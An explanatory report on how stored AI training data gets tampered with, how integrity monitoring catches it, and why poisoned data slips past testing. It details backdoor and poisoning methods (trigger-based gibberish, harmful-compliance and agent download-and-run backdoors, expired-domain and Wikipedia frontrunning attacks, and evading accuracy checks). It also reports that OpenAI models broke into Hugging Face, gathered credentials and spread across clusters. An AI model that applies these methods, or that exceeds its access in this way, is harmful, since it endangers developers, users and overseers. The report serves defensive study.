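# Tampering with stored AI training data and detecting it by integrity monitoring

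## Stored training data, the supply chain and the detection window

Training data is the text, images, recordings or other examples from which a machine-learning model learns. A developer collects or buys the data, stores it for weeks or sometimes years, and then runs a program that uses it to train the model. While the data is in storage, anyone with write access to the files can tamper with them. Tampering means changing the data without permission, usually to make the trained model misbehave in a way that suits the attacker. Integrity monitoring is a way to detect such changes. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the data while it is still trustworthy, recomputes the fingerprint repeatedly, and investigates if the result no longer matches the original.

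The attacker's aim is usually data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input, and then behaves as the attacker intended. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built several backdoors, including one that made a language model print gibberish after a trigger phrase and another that made a model answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets can also turn a coding agent into a route to remote code execution, where the attacker runs programs on someone else's machine.

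### From collection to the training run

The data supply chain is the set of people, organisations, tools and storage that data passes through before a developer trains a model on it. For a language model, it often starts with a crawler that fetches web pages, or with contractors who write example questions and answers. Many developers skip that step and download data that others have gathered. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, gives the example of Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose open archive holds over 250 billion web pages, and notes that Amazon's cloud business and the community site Kaggle both host datasets from other parties. The data may well be stored first on somebody else's server, such as a vendor's or a public hub's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked one such hub, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

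The developer then copies the data into its own raw storage, typically a "bucket", a named container in a cloud storage service. A cleaning program reads the raw files, removes duplicates, page menus and junk, and writes a new set of files. Some data also needs labels, meaning the correct answer for each example ("spam", "cat", "helpful reply"). Annotators add these, often at a separate company that receives the data and sends it back. Finally, a program shuffles the documents and packs them into shards, large files of similar size that many machines can read in parallel. The training program may not open a shard until weeks after it was completed.

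CSF Tools' *SC-28*, a copy of a NIST security control, treats information as at rest when it is on a system component such as a hard disk, a storage network or a database and is neither in process nor in transit. By that definition, data on the path above is at rest in at least five places: the vendor or hub, the raw bucket, the cleaned files, the labelling company and the shard store. Backups add more. Each place holds its own copy and has its own list of people and programs that may write to it. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) notes that datasets "rarely stay within one trust domain".

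The effect of tampering depends on which copy the attacker changes. An edit to the shards goes directly into the next training run. An edit to the raw files has no effect until someone runs the cleaning program again, but every copy made after that contains the edit, and those copies look normal because the developer's own tools made them.

An attacker can also poison data before it is collected, by planting bad content at its public source. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American and allied agencies, describes two ways to do this. Some image datasets are lists of web links, and an attacker can buy linked domains that have expired and replace the images. For one such dataset, COYO-700M, the agencies put the cost of an effective attack as low as $60. The second method uses Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times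 twice a month. An attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot so that it captures the edits before volunteers can revert them. An analysis that the agencies cite found that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way.

A fingerprint can reveal only changes made after it was recorded. Sherman points out that integrity controls on scraped data catch modifications made after the scrape but cannot show that someone poisoned the page beforehand. A curator can catch earlier changes by recording fingerprints sooner. If the curator of a link list publishes a fingerprint of each picture when adding its link, downloaders can detect pictures that have changed since then. The NSA and its partners recommend publishing fingerprints this way.

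### Integrity and secrecy

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines data integrity as the property that data has not undergone change, destruction or loss "in an unauthorized or accidental manner". Data confidentiality is the property that data has not been disclosed to anyone without authority to know it. A public dataset has no confidentiality, but its integrity may still matter a great deal. Shirey adds that integrity concerns whether the data values stay constant, not what they represent or how trustworthy their source is, so a dataset full of falsehoods can have perfect integrity. The NSA guidance uses a wider definition that includes where the data came from, but a fingerprint can test only for integrity in Shirey's narrower sense.

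People most often confuse the two properties when they consider encryption. Cloud providers encrypt stored files by default, but this doesn't stop someone with write access from tampering with them. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* explains that Amazon's S3 storage service encrypts each object as it writes it to disk and decrypts it on request, and that encrypted and unencrypted objects work the same way for a user with valid permissions. An attacker who steals the password of an engineer with read and write access to the bucket can therefore download a shard in plain text, edit it and upload the poisoned version, which the service encrypts as it did the original.

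Encryption at rest protects the data if someone steals the disk. A developer can also keep the keys in a separate key service and require a second permission to use them, which blocks some intruders. However, the accounts that clean and pack the data need both permissions, which makes them the most useful accounts for an attacker to steal.

The official control, SC-28, lets an organisation choose whether to protect the confidentiality of its information at rest, its integrity, or both. An organisation can choose confidentiality alone, encrypt everything, and report that it protects its information at rest. Anyone judging whether training data is safe should check which option the organisation chose.

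### Checksums, hashes and signatures

To detect a change without keeping a second full copy, a developer needs a short value that depends on the whole file. The simplest kind is a checksum. A toy version gives each letter its position in the alphabet and adds up the positions, so "cat" gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24. If a disk fault turns the "c" into a "d", the sum becomes 25 and the error shows. But the sum can't detect reordered letters, because "act" also gives 24.

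The cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a common checksum that Shirey describes as a tool for detecting accidental changes and expressly not a cryptographic hash. Its 32-bit form has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and its arithmetic is simple enough to run backwards. An attacker can edit a file, work out which four extra bytes will restore the old checksum, and append them. A checksum suffices for accidental changes because they aren't chosen to preserve its value.

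A cryptographic hash solves this problem. It is a short, fixed-length value computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a whole shard. dti-techs' *Practical Foundations in Cybersecurity* gives the example of "hello", whose SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba5. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the first. Flipping one label in a table of 100,000 rows likewise changes the table's hash completely, so a mismatch doesn't show how large the change was or where it is. Locating the change requires separate hashes for smaller pieces of the table, or a tree of hashes.

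IASA's *Integrity and Checksums*, a guideline for sound and audiovisual archivists, warns that MD5, an older hash function, no longer protects against deliberate damage. Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 value, so a dishonest vendor could provide a clean shard for inspection and then deliver a poisoned one with the same hash.

Even a strong hash offers little protection if it is stored next to the data, because an attacker with write access can edit the shard, compute the new hash, and overwrite the old one. Defenders can keep the hash somewhere the attacker cannot write, or use a digital signature, a value that the signer makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the signer hashes the content and signs the short hash, and the recipient hashes the content again and checks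 the signature against the result. The attacker can still compute a new hash but cannot sign it. A valid signature also identifies whose key approved the data. A signature does not help if the attacker steals the key or edits the data before an honest employee signs it.

Cleaning and packing legitimately change the bytes, so a signature on the raw files does not cover the shards made from them. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) therefore proposes a pipeline in which each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it.

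*Sentry* mentions the widely used ECDSA as an example of a signature algorithm. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell whether ECDSA is among them. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and use different mathematics. The NSA and its partners had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets in 2025, and a developer setting up signing now has little reason to choose anything else.

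### The running example and the attack timeline

According to Shirey, an integrity service can only detect a change and report it, so hashes and signatures cannot prevent one. How useful the report is depends on when it arrives.

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document in a corpus of that size had that length, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents and, at roughly four bytes a token, take up about 1 terabyte. If it were split into 1,000 shards, each would hold about 1 gigabyte, or 155,000 documents. The 250 poisoned documents that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor would make up 0.00016% of the tokens and would all fit in a single shard. These figures only illustrate the proportions, since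 real documents vary enormously in length and the leading developers train on far more text.

Now suppose that an attacker goes after shard 480, on these invented dates:

| Event | Date | Days since the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains write access | 1 March | −9 |
| Attacker alters shard 480 | 10 March | 0 |
| Training program reads shard 480 | 20 April | 41 |
| Developer releases the model | 15 July | 127 |
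| Users notice the misbehaviour | 30 September | 204 |

The lead time is the time from an alteration until training reads the altered data, here 41 days. The detection window is the time from the alteration until its discovery. If the developer never checks the stored data and learns of the problem from users, the window is 204 days. If the alteration plants a backdoor whose trigger nobody but the attacker types, the developer may never discover the alteration.

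The outcome depends on which of the two intervals is shorter, both measured from the alteration. A developer who discovers the change on day 7 restores shard 480 from a clean copy, and the model never learns from the poisoned text. A developer who discovers it on day 60 is too late to prevent that and has to decide whether to throw away part of a training run. By day 150, there is also a released model to deal with. During the nine days before the alteration, the intruder was inside the system but every file was still intact, so comparing hashes could not have revealed the intrusion, though access logs might have.

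Lead time also varies within one dataset. If training starts on 1 April and the program reads 25 shards a day in order, the lead time might be 22 days for shard 1 and 61 days for shard 1,000. A developer cannot count on even 22 days, because the attacker chooses when to tamper. Someone who knows the training schedule can wait until the evening before a shard is read, leaving the developer a few hours to detect the change.

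## Finding who can change the stored data

An attacker who wants to alter shard 480 the evening before training reads it needs write access by then. The developer can find out much earlier who has that access by drawing up an inventory of every copy of the data and every person and program that can write to each copy. In many of the incidents described below, the weak point was an access right that somebody had granted too broadly or forgotten to withdraw.

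### Drawing up the inventory

*Poisoned Acoustics*, a study of a model that recognises vehicles by their sound, includes a table that rates how exposed each stage of the training pipeline is to label flipping, such as calling a truck a car, and to planted backdoors. The raw recordings, which contain sound but no labels, rate low for label flipping and high for backdoors. The annotation files, which hold the labels, get the opposite ratings. The file that lists the processed clips with their labels rates high for both. Split files, which assign each clip to training or testing, rate high for label flipping and medium for backdoors.

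One row in the table is the program that turns recordings into spectrograms, the pictures of sound that the model learns from. People can easily leave such code out of an inventory, but someone who can edit it can change every file it produces without write access to any of those files.

The ratings are judgements, and another developer's would differ. The table also doesn't list possible attackers. *Poisoned Acoustics* assumes an attacker who can write to any unsigned stage, such as a malicious insider or a compromised annotation company. A developer has to work out which people and companies have that access.

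An investigator starts with the storage system's permission list and expands every group into its members. They then add people who could give themselves permission, such as storage administrators, and people who can edit the programs that write to the storage system. Finally, they search code and configuration files for keys, passwords and access links, because some of these grant write access without appearing on any permission list.

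Here is a small inventory for the developer in the running example, with invented staff. The developer also buys labelled questions and answers from a vendor for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The inventory lists each service account, an account used by a program rather than a person, under the program's name.

| Copy | Needs to write | Can also write | When an edit reaches a model |
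|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's store | Vendor's annotators | Vendor's engineers and administrators | After the next delivery |
| Public hub | Dataset's maintainers | Hub staff, anyone with a maintainer's token | After the next download |
| Raw bucket | Download program | 12 engineers, cleaning program, 2 storage administrators | After the next cleaning run |
| Shards | Packing program | 12 engineers, training program, AI coding agent, 2 storage administrators | Next training run |
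| Label files | Import program | 12 engineers, vendor's old upload account, 2 storage administrators | Next fine-tuning run |
| Split files | 1 engineer | 11 other engineers, AI coding agent, 2 storage administrators | Next training run |
| Caches near the processors | Copying program | Anyone who can log in to the training machines | Current training run |
| Backups | Backup program | 2 storage administrators | After someone restores them |

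Seventeen people and programs can write to the shards, but only the packing program needs to. The engineers and the training program only have to read them. The AI coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, got its access because an engineer started it under their own account. If the developer takes write permission away from the engineers, the training program and the agent, fourteen in all, only the packing program and the two administrators can still write to the shards. The developer can't easily remove the administrators' access because somebody has to manage the storage.

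The last two rows, caches and backups, are often overlooked. A cache is a temporary copy on fast disks beside the processors, and an edit there enters the current run even if every shard in the bucket is intact. Backups matter even though nobody trains on them, because the developer would restore shard 480 from one. An administrator who alters both the shard and its backup leaves no clean copy to restore.

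Some people with write access need it for their work. An annotator can't label data without changing the label file, so limiting permissions does little to stop a dishonest annotator. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, treats insider manipulation and crowdsourced labelling as one route for poisoning. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to protect data against both insiders and intruders from the moment the data is taken in, and to have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision so a bad edit can be traced.

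### Access links and tokens

The best-documented case of excessive write access involves Microsoft. Its AI researchers had put a link in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that anyone could download their image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files, among them backups of two employees' computers. The link also granted "full control", although read-only access would have been enough. Anyone who found it could have deleted or overwritten files, including the models offered for download.

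The link had been in the repository since July 2020. In October 2021, the day after its first expiry date, Microsoft extended it to 2051. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. Microsoft had not made the link read-only, limited it to the public files, or given it an early expiry date. Wiz reported that an attacker could have overwritten the files, but did not report that anyone had.

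An ordinary permission review would probably have missed this link because it would have shown the storage account as private. The browser creates links of this type, which Microsoft calls account SAS tokens, on the user's own computer by signing them with the account's key. The cloud service keeps no record of them, so an administrator cannot list them. The account's access logs, if turned on, show only the links that somebody is using. To cancel one link, the administrator must replace the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with it.

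Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate storage account and using a different type of link, which is tied to a named user and expires after at most seven days. A developer who has old links of the risky type can replace the account key and learn from any complaints who was using them.

Public hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosted about 250,000 datasets in late 2023, have a similar weakness. Hugging Face lets programs log in with a token, a string of characters used instead of a password, and programmers sometimes publish code that contains their tokens. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens, then used Hugging Face's login service to check which ones still worked. It found 1,681 valid tokens, of which 655 (39%) had write permission.

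Some of the tokens gave write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. The researchers created an empty model repository called "test" under the account of Meta's Llama models to show that the access was real. They did not report altering any dataset, or finding one that someone else had altered. Lasso told the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day.

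The owners could have used read-only tokens for programs that only download files, and kept all their tokens out of published code. The datasets' users were most at risk but could take neither precaution. A developer who downloads a dataset from a hub cannot know how many tokens its maintainers have issued or where those tokens are. The "public hub" row of the inventory will therefore always be incomplete, and the developer should treat each new download as a file that strangers may have edited.

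### Vendors, software packages and AI agents

The inventory lists the packing program as one entry, but like most programs it loads software packages, which are ready-made code written by other people. Each package runs with the program's permissions. If an attacker slips malicious code into one of them, that code can write to the shards. It can also send the program's cloud keys to the attacker, who can then log in from anywhere.

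In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP did this on a large scale. It first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for known weaknesses. The bad version was then installed by the automated build system of LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting applications to AI services, and the attackers used it to insert malicious code into LiteLLM. According to TechInformed, the campaign spread from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days and to a third package, Telnyx, three days later.

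According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes but exposed cloud keys, passwords for publishing software and other credentials. The security firm CloudSEK put the number of affected organisations at about 2,500, but it reconstructed who was exposed and did not count confirmed break-ins.

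One of the victims was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, and the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor would not say whether the intruders had accessed or misused customers' data. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*).

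These reports all describe theft, and none describes anyone altering a dataset. But a stolen key often allows uploading as well as downloading, so a customer who wanted to rule out alteration would need pre-breach hashes of Mercor's deliveries.

LiteLLM suffered a second compromise in October 2026, partly through an AI agent's credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. On 27 May someone at the company published a configuration file containing the administrator key for an internal platform where AI agents write code and propose changes. A colleague deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to take over the platform.

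The agents needed only a GitHub token that could propose changes to a few repositories. The platform instead held an unrestricted token belonging to the GitHub organisation's owner. The attacker extracted it and used it to steal the tokens of two engineers. GitHub's rules then blocked the attacker from changing the release process, because changes to that code required a review and a designated person's approval. But an owner can override those rules, and the attacker did so with the owner's token.

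Publishing a release also normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

An inventory of who can write to the data should include people who can change the access rules, even if the current rules forbid them to write. Requiring two people's approval stops a single intruder only if the two people's credentials are kept in different places. LiteLLM's safeguard appeared to require two independent people, but one intruder held both of their tokens.

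The malicious LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI, the public index where programmers get Python packages, for a little under two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program being run never used LiteLLM. A developer listing the packages that could write to the shards should therefore include every package installed on the packing machine, not just those the packing program loads.

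Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Martin notes that this fits the known crime of running AI services at somebody else's expense. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and nobody had reported altered training data.

Attackers can also gain access through data that comes from outside. OpenAI's models used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two features that let a dataset run code on the machine processing it. The models then collected cloud credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's logs recorded more than 17,000 events.

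Hugging Face's system lacked a restriction on what a dataset could do. A program that only needs to read examples should not run code that arrives with them, and the machine that opens unfamiliar files should not hold credentials for any other system. Hugging Face has since closed both code paths and found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. The models reached a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether those were still intact.

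### Datasets that consist of web addresses

Some image datasets are lists of web links. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its pictures without changing the list. This is called split-view poisoning because the developer downloads a different picture from the one the curator saw when indexing the address. It is a borderline case of tampering with stored data, since the attacker never touches the curator's or the developer's storage. In the inventory, the owner of every listed domain counts as a writer until the download is complete. LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, includes links to roughly 5.6 million domains.

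Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). When they trained a model on LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned images, it misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. They had to choose images with suitable captions, though, and budgeted $1,000 for the domains.

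Old lists are easier to attack because more of their domains have expired, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought the expired domains that hosted 0.1% of its images.

The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error to avoid poisoning anything. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of a dataset's addresses on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

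The $60 figure is now mostly of historical interest for LAION-400M, because its maintainers have added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures. Carlini and colleagues report the same change for LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang, CC3M and CC12M. Two older collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes. COYO-700M has only perceptual hashes, which stay the same when someone resizes a picture. An attacker can design a poisoned picture that has the same perceptual hash as the original. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out after the researchers first published their warning, but without cryptographic hashes.

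Published hashes help only if the downloading program checks them. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for PubFig and the six for FaceScrub, and only one script for each dataset could check hashes. They added a checking option to img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged, but the user has to turn it on. Some users may leave it off because an exact hash check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized.

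In frontrunning, the other attack from the first section, someone edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot. It works because the timing is regular. The English snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of the month, and several programs go through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. The researchers could use the previous snapshot to predict when a program would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Roughly a third of reverts take longer than an hour, so a well-timed edit can be copied before it is reverted. Other languages are often more exposed than English. Across the editions studied, an attacker could poison between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. These are estimates from past edits, and Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would lower the share in practice.

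A hash can't detect the malicious edit here, because the first official copy already contains it. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### How many real cases there are

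As of December 2026, there are no publicly confirmed cases in which someone altered stored training data and a production model then learned from it. In every incident above, someone had or could have had write access, but no report establishes that they used it to change training data.

Carlini and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that such attacks are rare. They searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. In CC3M, where they had the original images for comparison, they found only one such domain, and its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found more than 170 million changed images, examined a sample of a few thousand domains, and saw nothing malicious. These results suggest that split-view poisoning was rare in the two datasets up to about 2022, but they don't cover buckets, label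 files or backups, which outsiders can't search.

For those, the public has to rely on what companies disclose. Hugging Face's later investigation found no database writes from the machines it examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings are limited, and that finding no unauthorised package doesn't mean the intruder had no write access. Old incidents are even harder to investigate. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, logs the use of access links only if the customer has turned on logging for that account. Its default usage statistics go back 93 days, but the Microsoft link was public for almost three years.

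We can't infer how common these attacks are from the lack of reported cases. To confirm that somebody altered a file, an investigator needs a clean copy or a hash from before the alteration, so a developer who kept neither can't report a case even if one occurred. A developer who does find one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Nobody knows how likely a successful alteration is to be both discovered and made public. If the chance were 5% per attack, the chance of having heard of none after ten attacks would be about 60% (0.95^10). If it were 50% per attack, the chance of having heard of none would be only 0.1%.

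One good reason to think the true number is low is that the known intruders mostly wanted quick money. Lapsus$ extorts its victims, and the October attacker seems to have wanted free computing. Poisoning data benefits an attacker only months later, if at all, and only if the attacker has a use for a misbehaving model. It would suit a state or a determined competitor better than a criminal gang, and such an attacker would also take more care not to be noticed.

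## Why altered data usually shows only in production

A developer who has no earlier fingerprint of the stored files can only check them by testing the model trained on them. This is unreliable because most tampering that is useful to an attacker changes the model's behaviour in only a few situations, which the developer's tests seldom include. The alteration therefore usually goes unnoticed until after release, if it is noticed at all.

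### From shard 480 to the released model

Suppose the attacker in the running example replaces 250 documents in shard 480 with poisoned ones of the same length, so the file size doesn't change. When the training program opens the shard on 20 April, the file is in the right format and full of readable text. An ordinary training program doesn't compare that text with what the packing program wrote, so it raises no error.

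Engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text it is reading. A gross fault, such as a shard of scrambled bytes, makes the loss jump. But if one document in a batch of 1,000 is poisoned and has five times the loss of the others, the average loss for that batch rises by only 0.4%, which is hard to tell from the ordinary variation between batches. Poisoned text in fluent English might not raise the loss even that much.

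Tests can also miss altered data, because developers usually set aside part of their own data for testing and often keep it in the same storage as the rest. In the inventory above, fourteen people and programs have permission to edit the split files but don't need it. If someone relabels trucks as cars in both the training and the test data, the model's wrong answers match the wrong labels, and the test counts them as correct.

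Developers also use public benchmarks, which are standard question sets from outside the company. An attacker with access to the developer's storage may be unable to edit those. However, a benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, so a failure on one narrow subject barely changes it.

If the attacker has planted a backdoor, the test questions are unlikely to contain its trigger. A well-chosen trigger is also impractical to guess. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four and a half years to try them all.

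### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient amount. The other 36, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice that amount.

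Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Anyone who read one would see that something was wrong with it, but 155 million documents are too many for people to read.

The researchers then gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally.

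Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times their share for the largest model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would get harder as datasets grew. In the running example, 0.1% of the data would be all of shard 480, while 250 documents are one in every 620 in that shard.

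An attacker who edits a single shard concentrates the poison in one part of training, which could affect how well the attack works. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of density with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They made poisoned documents 10%, 25% or 50% of some batches, and found that the attack needed more of them when they were packed more tightly. One document in 620 is far below 10%, so the density of poison in shard 480 would probably not weaken the attack much. But the model would then train on 520 clean shards, which might weaken the backdoor.

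Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5-turbo. Their dataset contained harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a helpful answer. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and it succeeded about as often when they increased the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

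The fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and they scored close to models fine-tuned on clean data on standard benchmarks. They would therefore have passed a safety test that used only ordinary harmful requests.

The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that does little damage: it makes the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without first fine-tuning the model, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

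### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. The trigger was any file path (a file's location on the computer) containing the word "anthropic". When the agent encountered such a path, it was supposed to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time.

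Most people's file paths don't contain this trigger, but those at the attacker's target company may contain it constantly. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's machines, because employees' requests already contain the trigger. The backdoor also worked about equally well on paths that didn't appear in the poisoned documents. A tester outside the company could easily miss the backdoor even after typing thousands of realistic requests.

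The largest agent produced the malicious command on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. These figures count a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries, so an average success rate of about 8% per try could be enough to produce the 92.7%. This measure suits the attacker's situation, since the attacker gets many chances once people are using the agent, but a tester who stumbled on the trigger and tried it once might well see nothing wrong.

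The agents showed no sign of the backdoor on ordinary requests, producing the malicious command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of command-line tasks. After pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. At the end of training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time and got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent.

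Even a tester who knew the trigger could have missed the backdoor by testing too early. The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught the model that format, and the backdoor then appeared at close to full strength.

This attack needed much more poison than the gibberish one. The researchers also trained one model with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, using a trigger of ten rare punctuation marks, and the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. At 0.1% poison, the same kind of trigger averaged only 10.5%. So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor an attacker might want. But success rose with model size throughout, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this.

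An attacker who can write to the fine-tuning data may not need to alter the pretraining data. The attacks on coding agents that Minnich and colleagues describe start at fine-tuning. In the running example, a vendor's old upload account can still write to the label files.

### A failure that the average hides

An attack without a trigger can also go unnoticed if it affects a rare class. The experiments in *Poisoned Acoustics* used about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. The attack relabelled 48 truck recordings in the training data as cars without changing the audio. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as that of a model trained on the correct labels.

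Simple arithmetic explains why overall accuracy is a poor alarm here. It is the average of the accuracies for each class, weighted by how common the class is in the test data. Let β be the share of test recordings that are trucks. If accuracy on trucks falls from *a* to *b* and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by

β × (*a* − *b*).

Since *a* is at most 1 and *b* is at least 0, the score can't fall by more than β. For trucks, this limit is 2.7 percentage points, even if the model gets every truck wrong. For a class that makes up one recording in a thousand, it is 0.1 points. The limit doesn't depend on how the model works or how the attacker damaged it. It also applies to backdoors. The test data usually contains no inputs with the trigger, in which case β is zero and a backdoor that affects only those inputs can't lower the score.

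*Poisoned Acoustics* defines β as the class's share of the training data. Only the share in the test data matters, but the two are normally close.

The limit is sound, but the reported accuracy is harder to explain. In one experiment, the model classified 94.87% of the test trucks as cars, which fits 37 trucks out of 39. Thirty-nine is 15% of the roughly 260 trucks in the dataset, so the whole test set was probably about 1,440 recordings. If the clean model had classified those 37 trucks correctly, misclassifying them should have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, to about 85.0%. *Poisoned Acoustics* describes a loss of about this size as smaller than the variation between training runs. Yet the reported accuracies with 0, 48 and 96 relabelled trucks all lie between 87.4% and 87.6%, so a fall of 2.6 points would have been noticeable.

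The clean model may already have mistaken many trucks for buses or trams, so the poisoning would have replaced one wrong answer with another without lowering accuracy much. Or the clean model may have mistaken a few dozen cars for trucks, and the poisoned model stopped doing so and gained about as much on cars as it lost on trucks. *Poisoned Acoustics* doesn't give accuracy for each class, so readers can't tell whether either happened. If the clean model was bad at trucks, the attack did less damage than the 95.7% suggests.

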